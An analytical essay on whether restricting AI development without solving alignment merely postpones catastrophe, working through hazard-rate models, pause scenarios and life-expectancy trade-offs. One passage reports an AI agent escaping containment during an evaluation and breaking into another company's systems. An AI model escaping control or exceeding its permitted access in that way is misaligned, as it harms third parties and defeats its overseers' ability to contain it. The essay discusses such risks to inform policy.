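# Does Restricting AI Without Solving Alignment Only Postpone the Danger?

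## The claim that a restriction only buys time

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, including global catastrophe. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend; a misaligned system pursues other goals. Existing alignment methods are imperfect. Some critics argue that if a kind of AI is dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safe, the first step should be to decline to build it, or at least restrict its use, rather than to work on technical fixes. The usual reply is that a restriction only buys time, because training gets cheaper, more people become able to do it, the rules eventually fail, and someone builds the misaligned systems anyway.

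The leading AI systems are models, which are huge collections of numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of training compute, so a more efficient method produces an equally capable model with fewer operations. Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given moment, and few companies can afford to train them. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take them back.

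### Not building as an answer

Research on fairness in machine learning already has a name for the critics' point, the "solutionism trap". In 2019 Andrew Selbst and four co-authors described it as one of five traps for designers of fair software, and defined it as the failure to recognise that the best solution to a problem may not involve technology. (The word "solutionism" is older; *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019) credits it to Evgeny Morozov.) A designer who starts from the software never considers whether to build it. Their running example was software that predicts which defendants will miss their trial or reoffend. Engineers can work for years to make such predictions fairer, but a court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could also release, by default, everyone charged with a nonviolent crime, and it would then no longer need predictions for those defendants.

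The point Selbst and co-authors make also applies to catastrophes, though they were not writing about them, and people close to AI safety have made it about their own field. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a community that usually responded to the idea of slowing AI research with "of course not" and then tended to drop the subject. The essay's first guess is that trying to slow some of this research is "probably" right. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, which its author wrote after a 12-week course on AI safety, criticizes people for treating the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches humans across most intellectual work) as an axiom. It says they argue only about when AGI will come and whether anyone can align it.

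The reply, however, depends on a difference between the two cases. When a court rejects a piece of software, its defendants are no worse off if the court in the next county buys a copy. But if a misaligned AI system could do catastrophic harm far from where it was built, one developer's refusal to build it protects people only as long as every other capable developer also refuses.

### The reply, step by step

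Spelled out, the reply has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls, because chips improve and algorithmic efficiency rises.
2. As the cost falls, more companies and states can pay it, and eventually small groups can.
3. Restrictions lapse. They expire, a later government repeals them, somebody evades them, or the agreement behind them collapses.
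4. When that happens, nobody has solved alignment.
5. Therefore capable misaligned systems become possible after all, only later.

The first two premises are the best supported. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, observes that a few years after an enormous team builds a frontier system, tiny teams with limited resources can often outperform it. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that research on algorithms is harder for regulators to monitor than access to chips. So if a restriction limits chips while the research continues, any computing power that escapes the restriction can do more every year. People who find the reply convincing often picture a deadline that an agreement among the big developers would move back, but that only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software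 would remove.

The third premise is shakier, at least as a general law. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites bans in other fields, including one concerning human genomes, and says it is unclear whether they will ever be lifted unless enforcement becomes infeasible. Some proposed restrictions on AI also have no expiry date. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. But the exception for infeasible enforcement is a large one, and premises 1 and 2 give reasons to expect it to apply, because a ban that is easy to police when five companies can break it is harder to police when five thousand can.

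How much evasion matters depends on how much damage a single evader can do. In a 2002 paper that Nielsen quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted ozone-destroying chemicals with self-replicating nanobots. An imperfectly enforced ban may be enough for the chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with the nanobots. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly, and compares them to house locks, which are well worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Much of the dispute is about whether AI is more like the chemicals or the nanobots. If one misaligned system anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, an imperfect restriction does little more than postpone the first breach, unless people use the delay to make a breach survivable. If the harm instead grows with the number of systems and careless operators, an imperfect restriction prevents some of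 it outright.

The fourth premise is a stipulation, and granting it is the way to test whether delay has any value of its own. But a technical solution might not be permanent either, which weakens the reply's unstated contrast between temporary restrictions and a permanent solution. Nielsen calls this a stability problem: a developer who aligns one system has done nothing about the systems its enemies build. Cheap training and many developers threaten any safeguard that every developer has to adopt, including a method of alignment. Someone might skip it to save money, or because they want a system with other goals. So a world that had solved alignment might need restrictions as well.

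### The technological completion conjecture

The reply rests on an older idea about technology in general, which Bostrom (2009) named the technological completion conjecture in *The Future of Humanity* and took up again in *Superintelligence* (2014). The conjecture holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide will eventually be obtained. Bostrom reasons that neglecting one line of research does not block the capability for good. Either people reach it by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort.

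This claim is about what happens eventually, which can take a long time. Flying paper lanterns apparently existed before the year 200, but nobody went up in a hot-air balloon, which works on the same principle, until 1783. Bostrom also lists two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible yet so difficult that no amount of effort reaches it. Or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even while research in general continues. A lasting restriction on one kind of AI would be a case of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that such a restriction must fail assumes the point in dispute. Nielsen offers a possible example from nuclear power, where public opposition seems to have made certain designs so expensive to pursue that nobody developed them, even without a direct ban. One can object that, in that case, those designs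 never had large commercial potential. Nielsen replies that commercial potential isn't fixed, since public sentiment can change it radically.

Even if the conjecture is true, it is not enough to support the reply. Bostrom says that obtaining a capability does not imply using it in any particular way, or at all, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and institutions in place when they do. Delaying a technology can change both.

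### Three readings of "only buys time"

"Only buys time" can mean that the danger still exists later, that the restriction leaves the total probability of catastrophe unchanged, or that the delay was worth nothing. People shift between these meanings without noticing, but the premises above support only the first.

The parents of a two-year-old put a fence around their deep garden pond, and the fence will rot away in three years. The child will learn to swim by the age of five, and the family will move away when the child is eleven. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the yearly risk of drowning beside an open pond is 30 in 100,000 for a child who cannot swim and 3 in 100,000 for one who can. Without the fence, the child spends three years at the higher risk and six at the lower, for a total risk of about 108 in 100,000. With the fence, assuming it works while it stands, only the six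 lower-risk years remain, for a total of about 18 in 100,000. Once the fence has rotted, the pond is as deep as before, so the first reading is true. But the total risk has fallen by five-sixths, so the second reading is false, and therefore so is the third.

In the example, the swimming lessons lowered the risk without making the pond itself safer. For AI, their counterpart would be non-technical protection, meaning laws, institutions, defences and habits that lower the risk without making the AI itself aligned.

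If instead the child never learns to swim, and will spend nine years beside the open pond whenever the fence comes down, the total risk is about 270 in 100,000 with or without the fence, and the second reading is correct. The third is still wrong, because the child first gets three safe years, which any parent would value. Which version is closer to AI depends on the hazard rate (the chance of catastrophe per unit of time) and on whether it falls while people wait.

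Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how natural it is to move from the first reading, that we will have to face the danger from AI at some point, to the second, that the danger will be just as great whenever we face it. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence carries "dangers that we will have to face at some point no matter what", and that getting it early is desirable because it would help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. This follows if the danger from AI is fixed and faced only once, since waiting would leave that danger unchanged and prolong exposure to the other risks. But moving from the first reading to the second requires a separate argument that the odds will be no better later.

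### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction, in the broad sense, is any rule or decision by a state, treaty body or company that limits AI training, research or deployment. The main kinds of restriction are vulnerable to different parts of the claim that they only buy time.

A limit on training compute bans training runs above some number of operations, for instance 10^27 FLOP. Carlsmith regards computing power as a significant source of leverage because frontier AI needs so much of it and the chips come through a very specific supply chain. That chain includes ASML, which according to Nielsen has a de facto monopoly on advanced photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. Nielsen guesses that replicating ASML's advantage might take well over a decade. Premise 1 is the weak point, because a ceiling fixed in FLOP permits more capable models each year as algorithms improve.

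Limits on research address that weak point directly by slowing the discovery of better algorithms, but they are also the hardest to verify. One way around this difficulty is to ration the computing power that companies spend on research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes combining such rationing with a tax on deployment that depends on a model's capability. It argues that a plain pause does not put the extra time in the critical windows of capability, where people most need it.

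A limit on deployment lets developers train a model but controls who may use it and for what. It can keep a dangerous capability away from the public, but it does nothing about what happens inside the company. For example, in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its containment during an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that the agent ran on an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release.

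Finally, a company can pause its own training or hold back its own model. This needs no legislation and can start the same day, but it binds nobody else, so premise 2 applies from the beginning.

### Why the question is live in 2026

That last weakness is the main complaint of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of frontier AI companies published on July 28. It had 1,324 signatories when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI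 development. They do not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

Opponents turned premise 2 into an argument against slowing down at all. President Trump told reporters that the United States is ahead of China in AI and that he wants to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Supporters disagree about what the extra time would be for. Amodei wrote in September that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, so the value of the delay would depend on technical progress. The July signatories list other uses, including addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reaction appears in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter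 Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, doubts that security measures and oversight are worth much, because he expects human security measures to be futile once machines are improving themselves in earnest. If he is right, non-technical protection helps mainly by keeping anyone from building such machines. If people can still contain the systems that arrive after a delay, better security and closer oversight could lower the risk even with alignment unsolved.

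## Formal models: when waiting changes the chance of catastrophe

In the pond example, the fence lowered the total risk because the child was learning to swim while the fence was up. Economists have built models of technological catastrophe that calculate total risk in the same way for dangers that change over time. We can use these models to work out which assumptions make a delay useful, useless or harmful.

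### Adding up the risk

The hazard rate, $\lambda$, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard, $H$, is the hazard rate added up over a period, which is the area under the curve if one plots $\lambda$ against time. The probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

The formula uses an exponential because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. To survive a year, people have to survive every day of it, so their chance of survival is a product of many numbers slightly below one. As the intervals get shorter, that product approaches $e^{-H}$. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper on rules for slowing AI companies, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts a year. $H$ is then 0.12 and $P$ is about 11 percent, slightly less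 than the 12 percent that adding the monthly hazards would give. The gap is wider for larger hazards. An $H$ of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent, and doubling $H$ raises the probability only to about 94 percent.

Since $P$ depends only on $H$, a restriction that delays a hazard without changing its size leaves the total probability $P$ unchanged.

Survival over an unlimited future is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep $H$ finite. A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a thousand years, and that chance approaches certainty as time goes on. A hazard that starts ten times higher, at 1 percent a year, but halves every decade gives only about a 13 percent chance over all time.

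### State hazard and step hazard

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard builds up for as long as systems of a given capability exist, because the longer a deployed model runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long one waits before making it, because nobody yet knows the stronger model's properties. Gan compares state hazard to the risk of each day spent high on a mountain, and step hazard to the risk of each stretch of climbing.

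The reply that a restriction only buys time treats AI mainly as one large step. Opponents of slowing down more often appeal to state hazard. The world already contains nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, so waiting longer means more years of living with them.

### From years to technology levels

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster technological progress raises or lowers the chance that civilization ever destroys itself. They begin with pure state hazard. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, $A$, which keeps rising, so cumulative hazard is

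$$H = \int \lambda(A(t))\,dt.$$

Technology passes through each level exactly once, so one can add up the hazard level by level instead of year by year. Let $v$ be the speed of progress, meaning the number of units by which $A$ rises in a year. Crossing a small interval $dA$ then takes $dA/v$ years, and

$$H = \int \frac{\lambda(A)}{v(A)}\,dA.$$

Speed now appears only in the denominator. Faster progress takes people through the same levels but shortens their stay at each one, so it lowers $H$ even if the next level is more dangerous than the present one. In this model, acceleration therefore improves the chance of survival, even though people living through it would see the hazard rate rise and might well think it a mistake. The exception is when $H$ is infinite at the current pace of progress. Catastrophe is then certain, and a temporary change of speed alters only its date, although a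 permanent acceleration can sometimes make $H$ finite and survival possible.

Adding step hazard takes one more term. If $h(A)$ is the state hazard per year at level $A$ and $k(A)$ is the step hazard per unit of progress, then, as Gan writes it,

$$H = \int \left[\frac{h(A)}{v(A)} + k(A)\right] dA.$$

Suppose developers take three years to cross a stretch of capability, the state hazard is 0.02 a year, and the advances themselves add 0.10. Then $H$ is 0.16, and the probability of catastrophe is about 15 percent. If a restriction doubles the crossing time, the advances still add 0.10, but the state hazard adds 0.12 instead of 0.06, and the probability rises to about 20 percent. A single dangerous experiment is the special case with no state hazard, so delaying it does not change the probability.

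Stopping for good, by contrast, changes where the integral ends. The levels above the stopping point never contribute, so people avoid the risks of advancing further. But they stay at the current level forever, and any state hazard there, however small, adds up to certain catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a reset of the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and after enough replays one would presumably end in catastrophe.

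In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, stagnation eventually makes catastrophe certain, but that result is almost irrelevant to a ban that lasts a few decades. They set the current hazard at roughly 0.1 percent a year, following a much-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. At that rate, stagnation would take 223 years to accumulate as much risk as one gamble with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and 693 years to match a gamble with a 50 percent chance.

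### Protection that improves with the calendar

The argument for speed also assumes that everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say so, and add that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research. A restriction on frontier AI is a similarly selective delay, since most other technology and all of law and politics can continue.

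They give a short example in which speed is fatal. Let the hazard rate be the product of two things, technology $A$, which makes the world more dangerous, and an index $x$ of policies and tools that make it safer:

$$\lambda(t) = A(t)\,x(t), \qquad x(t) = (1+t)^{-2}.$$

A smaller $x$ means better protection, and $x$ shrinks over time whatever happens to $A$. If technology grows as $(1+t)^k$, the hazard rate is $(1+t)^{k-2}$, and $H$ is $1/(1-k)$ for $k$ below 1. With $k = 0.5$, $H$ is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. With $k$ at 1 or above, technology grows too fast for protection to keep $H$ finite, and the chance of survival is zero. If $A$ does not grow at all ($k = 0$), $H$ is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. So permanent stagnation of the dangerous technology, which made catastrophe certain in the previous model, gives the best chance of survival among these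 options.

The index $x$ is a formal counterpart of non-technical protection, and the two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about where protection comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think much of it comes from wealth. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and their lives more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough (specifically, if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1), a planner who weighs consumption against safety lets the hazard rise at first and then pushes it down towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve for pollution. Slower growth postpones the safe part of the curve.

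The effect is small in the paper's simulation, however. The simulation starts in 1949, the hazard begins to fall about a century later, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, ten years of stagnation at today's hazard would lower it by about as much. If those ten years also cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 19 percent, the benefit would outweigh that loss.

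The effect of waiting therefore depends heavily on whether protections against dangerous AI develop with time or with advances in AI. Liability law, inspection regimes and stockpiles of protective equipment take institutions years to build, and a restriction on AI mostly wouldn't slow that work. Automated repair of software flaws probably depends on capable AI, so a restriction may delay the protection along with the threat. The wealth argument also assumes that governments respond to danger roughly as the ideal planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner list this as a caveat and cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal.

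### When speed itself is dangerous

In the formula with both hazards, each advance carried a fixed risk however quickly the next one followed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this by letting the step hazard per year rise with the speed of progress to some power $\zeta$ (the Greek letter zeta). Dividing by speed again to count by level instead of by year, a stretch of progress contributes

$$\int k(A)\,v(A)^{\zeta - 1}\,dA.$$

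If $\zeta$ is 1, the speed cancels out, so the date of each gamble makes no difference. If $\zeta$ is 2, halving the speed halves the contribution. If $\zeta$ is one half, halving the speed raises the contribution by about 41 percent.

There are arguments for putting $\zeta$ on either side of 1. Rapid advances leave developers less time to understand one system before they train the next, and leave outsiders less time to react, which suggests a $\zeta$ above 1. But some safety measures cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own safety equipment. If an ideal planner responds to the danger in their model, faster progress can lower the risk even for some values of $\zeta$ above 1, because the higher hazard prompts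 more precaution. They do not put much weight on this result, and expect it to fail in other plausible models.

When there is state hazard and $\zeta$ is 2, each level contributes $h/v + kv$, which is smallest at $v = \sqrt{h/k}$. Progress can therefore be too slow or too fast. The safest speed falls as state hazard falls, but reaches zero only if state hazard does. In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high".

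2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, reads the revision as a case against technological pauses in general, on the ground that pausing only lengthens exposure. But according to a passage of the revision that 2PM quotes, permanent stagnation can lower the risk from advances by avoiding the advanced experiments, and faster growth raises this risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Even if the best growth rate for technology as a whole is positive, the best rate for one dangerous branch could be zero for a while.

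### A pause during which safety research achieves nothing

Gan applies the same accounting to AI and puts numbers on it. The scenario covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab moving at full speed gets from the first to the second in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, with half going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

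Research speed in the scenario rises with the square root of the computing power used for research, and better models speed it up further, tenfold by the end. Capability therefore rises slowly for a year and then quickly. The lab covers the upper half of the range in the last three months, which carry three quarters of the danger. At full speed, state hazard and step hazard each make up half of the total. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, $S$, which multiplies every later hazard by $e^{-S}$.

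Most of the paper is about what safety research can achieve, but Gan also calculates what happens if it achieves nothing and $S$ stays at zero. This case matches the reply's fourth premise, that nobody has solved alignment when the restriction ends. The table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe compared with full speed, in percentage points, for the main scenario and for a variant where the full-speed crossing takes 36 months.

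| Rule, if safety research produces nothing | 18-month crossing | 36-month crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the share of computing power for capability research | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| Lag on the models that the lab may use for research | +16.8 | +14.5 |
| 12-month pause at the start | −4.7 | −2.3 |
| Latest start at which a 12-month pause still lowers the risk | month 12.8 | month 30.0 |

In the main scenario, the limit cuts the research share from 50 percent to 7.7 percent, so the crossing takes 30 months instead of 18. The lab spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones near the top, without learning anything that would make them safer. The lag does more harm than the limit because it adds the most time at the end, where state hazard is highest. Models are improving fastest then, so having to do research with a model from 21 months earlier slows the lab most.

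The early pause lowers the risk because research goes faster afterward, which is not usually why people want a pause. While the lab waits, the only system around is the weakest one in the scenario, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds just 0.028 to cumulative hazard. When research resumes, the lab has four times the computing power it would have had at the same level without the pause. Because research speed grows with the square root of computing power, the lab moves twice as fast at first. The advantage shrinks as it climbs, but it still crosses the whole range in about 11 months instead of 18, and so reaches the final milestone only about five months late. The time saved at dangerous levels takes 0.201 off cumulative hazard. The net change is −0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 70.

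By the same calculation, a late pause raises the probability of catastrophe, because the lab already has a dangerous model during the year it waits. Starting the pause in month 15 raises the probability by 7.7 percentage points.

The gain therefore depends on computing power accumulating during the pause. If the restriction also stopped that growth, an early pause that taught nobody anything would add its 0.028 with no offsetting reduction, raising the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points. Crediting a pause with shortening the dangerous period seems odd, and a conclusion that depends on developers rushing afterwards deserves suspicion.

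### Overhang

Others expect the same accumulation to do harm by creating an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that builds up during a restriction and allows a fast jump when the restriction ends. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's warning that computing power left idle under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. Bostrom's work on timing also includes overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

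In Gan's model, the jump is harmless, even helpful, because step hazard is proportional to speed ($\zeta = 1$), so crossing a level adds the same step hazard at any speed. Gan says the faster catch-up could add risk if the hazard rose more than proportionally with speed.

Gan does not put a number on this, but we can calculate one from the published formulas. After a 12-month pause at the start, the lab resumes at twice the full-speed pace and slows to about 1.35 times the full-speed pace by the end. If step hazard rises with the square of speed and the full-speed danger stays the same, the faster pace adds about 0.29 to cumulative hazard. This exceeds the net 0.173 that the pause had saved, so the probability of catastrophe rises by roughly 3 percentage points instead of falling by 4.7. The break-even value of $\zeta$ is about 1.6. Nobody has measured $\zeta$ for AI, so we don't know whether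 the pause would raise or lower the probability of catastrophe in this case.

After a restriction, a lab can also resume at the old pace and use its extra computing power for customers or safety work. This avoids the extra step hazard of a jump, but gives up the time a jump would save at dangerous levels. The pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe only if it improves protection.

### How much protection would be enough

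Gan derives a simple test for a short pause after which development resumes at the old pace. Let $w$ be the hazard per month of standing still, $R$ the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead, and $m$ the fraction of later hazard that a month of waiting removes. The pause lowers the risk if

$$mR > w.$$

Gan has safety research in mind, but the inequality holds for anything that reduces the hazard at all the later stages by the same proportion. That could include better security at the labs or emergency plans.

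At the start of the main scenario, $R$ is 1.386 and $w$ is 0.00235, so $m$ only has to exceed 0.0017. A pause is therefore worthwhile if each month of it removes about 0.2 percent of the later danger, or roughly 2 percent over a year. The requirement rises steeply as the models get stronger, to about 4 percent a month by month 14.8 and more than 8 percent by month 15.9. Institutions might manage the initial rate, but it is hard to think of a law or habit that would remove more than 8 percent of the danger every month.

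A little progress in safety research also greatly changes the effects of the other rules. The limit on capability research comes with more computing power for safety research. At the productivity that Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, this rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 58.6 percentage points. At a quarter of that productivity, it still lowers the probability by 15.3 points. It raises the probability only when productivity is very low, by 4.6 points at a hundredth of the fitted value.

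Gan states repeatedly that all these magnitudes rest on judgments and are not estimates. The starting risk of 75 percent is high. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. With a lower starting risk, the early pause still helps, but less, because the hazard added and the hazard saved shrink in the same proportion. From a starting risk of 10 percent, the pause would save a little over one percentage point. The shape of the curve matters more than the starting risk, since the result depends on early models being far safer than late ones.

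The case in which safety research produces nothing raises a more serious problem about what happens after the last milestone. The main scenario assumes that the danger ends there, for example because a top AI still under control can help to align its successors. That assumption is strange if safety research never works. In Gan's variants with continuing danger, the later hazard falls toward zero only as safety knowledge grows. If that knowledge never grows, cumulative hazard increases without limit, and catastrophe is certain under every rule in the table. A delay can therefore change the eventual probability of catastrophe only if something, not necessarily alignment research, eventually reduces the danger.

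Gan also leaves rivals outside the model and represents them by a fixed limit on delay. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model rivals' choices directly in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms divide their resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk if they do. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. A limit on computing power could therefore make each attempt safer or more dangerous, depending on how many firms are competing. Splitting the same resources among more firms raises both the total speed and the risk, which is an argument against a restriction that holds back the leaders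 just long enough for many others to catch up.

### A ban that may lapse

None of these models includes the premise that restrictions lapse, but an invented example can. Suppose that building a certain AI system carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and that a ban on building it has a 5 percent chance of lapsing each year. When the ban lapses, someone builds the system immediately, and if no catastrophe follows, the danger is over.

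The chance that the ban lasts 20 years is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. So there is a 64 percent chance that somebody has made the attempt by then, and the probability of catastrophe within 20 years is half of that, about 32 percent. Without the ban, it would have been 50 percent in the first year. But the ban eventually lapses, and the probability rises to 50 percent in the long run. On these assumptions, people who say the ban only buys time are right that it doesn't change the total probability of catastrophe.

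Now let the danger of an attempt fall by 5 percent a year while the ban stands, through non-technical protection alone. It is 47.5 percent if the ban lapses in the first year, about 45 percent in the second, and so on. If $p$ is the yearly chance of a lapse and $d$ the yearly fall in the danger, the long-run probability is

$$P = 0.5 \times \frac{p(1-d)}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

With both at 5 percent, this comes to about 24 percent. The total risk has fallen by half, even though the ban is just as certain to end as before and nobody has solved alignment. The long-run probabilities for other values are as follows.

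| Yearly chance of a lapse | Danger does not fall | Falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| 5% | 50% | 42% | 24% | 16% |
| 20% | 50% | 48% | 40% | 32% |

The effect of a ban depends mostly on the ratio of the two rates. A ban that lasts 50 years on average gives slow institutions time to help, while one that lasts five years needs rapid improvement to make much difference. If the danger stays constant, neither ban changes the long-run chance of catastrophe.

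Two of the hazards described earlier would raise these figures. This ban lasts 20 years on average, so a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year from other sources would add about 2 percentage points. An overhang could add much more, since it makes the eventual attempt more dangerous the longer the ban lasts. If the danger of an attempt grew by 1 percent a year instead of shrinking, the long-run probability of catastrophe would be about 62 percent, and the ban would be worse than no ban.

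## Formal models: what waiting is worth to the people who live through it

If a ban on an AI system ends before the system has become any safer, the long-run chance of catastrophe is unchanged, but the people alive during the ban get the extra years.

Suppose developers will launch a dangerous AI system either today or in ten years, and on either date it has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that people have 40 years left on average, with the same 1-in-40 chance of dying every year, and that a successful launch would not improve their health. Launching today gives a life expectancy of 20 years. If the developers wait, the average person lives 8.8 of the next ten years, the survivors then face the 50 percent risk, and life expectancy is 24.4 years. The delay therefore adds 4.4 years per person, or about 35 billion years of life in a world of eight billion people, even though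 the launch is just as likely to kill everyone.

The answer can be different if the AI would also have saved lives. Let $p$ be the chance of catastrophe and $L$ the life expectancy after a successful launch. A launch after $t$ years then gives people alive today an average of

$$E(t) = 40 + e^{-t/40}\,[(1-p)L - 40]$$

more years. The factor $e^{-t/40}$ is the share of them who live to see the launch. If the bracket is negative, a longer delay is always better for them, and if it is positive, every year of delay costs them life. With $p$ at 50 percent, the two sides balance when $L$ is 80 years. With $p$ at 10 percent, they balance at about 44, so an AI that added even five years to the average life would make the delay a net loss for people now alive.

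### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects far more than five years. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that an aligned superintelligence could cure diseases, reverse aging and help prevent wars and engineered pandemics. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. The paper takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist.

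Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year. If everyone kept that rate for good, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once then beats never launching if

$$(1-p) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $p$ below about 97 percent.

The threshold depends almost entirely on how much people gain from success. If success brings a life expectancy of only 60 years, the threshold falls to 33 percent.

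### Launch risk that falls while people wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of launching later, when the system may be safer. Bostrom adds this by letting the launch risk decline from its initial value $p_0$ at a steady rate $r$, so that it is $p_0e^{-rt}$ after $t$ years. Let $m_0$ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40) and $m_1$ the chance after a successful one (1/1400). Life expectancy is then highest if developers launch when the risk has fallen to

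$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}.$$

If the risk is already below $p^*$, they should launch at once. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Then $r$ is about 0.105, $p^*$ is 19 percent, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. About a fifth of the people alive at the start die in the meantime.

The table gives Bostrom's waiting times for several cases, with the value of $p^*$ that follows from the formula.

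| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 58 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

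In this model, a temporary delay is never the best choice if there is no progress on safety. Developers should launch immediately, or never if the risk is above 97 percent. Very slow progress leads to nearly the same result. A 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year isn't worth waiting for, because 2.5 percent of the people who might benefit die every year. Very fast progress also makes the best delay short, because the safety work is soon finished.

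Bostrom mentions "other precautions" besides alignment research, so $r$ can also represent a decline in risk from non-technical protection. The ban discussed earlier, with a 5 percent yearly chance of lapsing, cut the long-run probability of catastrophe from 50 to about 24 percent because the danger fell by 5 percent a year. Yet with Bostrom's mortality figures, it slightly shortens the average life of people now alive, from 700 years to about 670, because a third of them die before the ban ends. If AI would extend lives enough, a policy can halve the risk to humanity and still leave the current population worse off.

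That comparison is close, though, and the constant death rate biases it against waiting. Deaths of 170,000 a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. The model has 2.5 percent dying in the first year because it spreads mortality evenly over time, whereas real deaths are concentrated in old age. It therefore overstates deaths during short delays by a factor of about three. At a launch risk of 20 percent, a short wait is worthwhile in the model only if the risk falls by more than 9 percent a year, but with the actual death rate, a fall of about 3 percent a year is enough.

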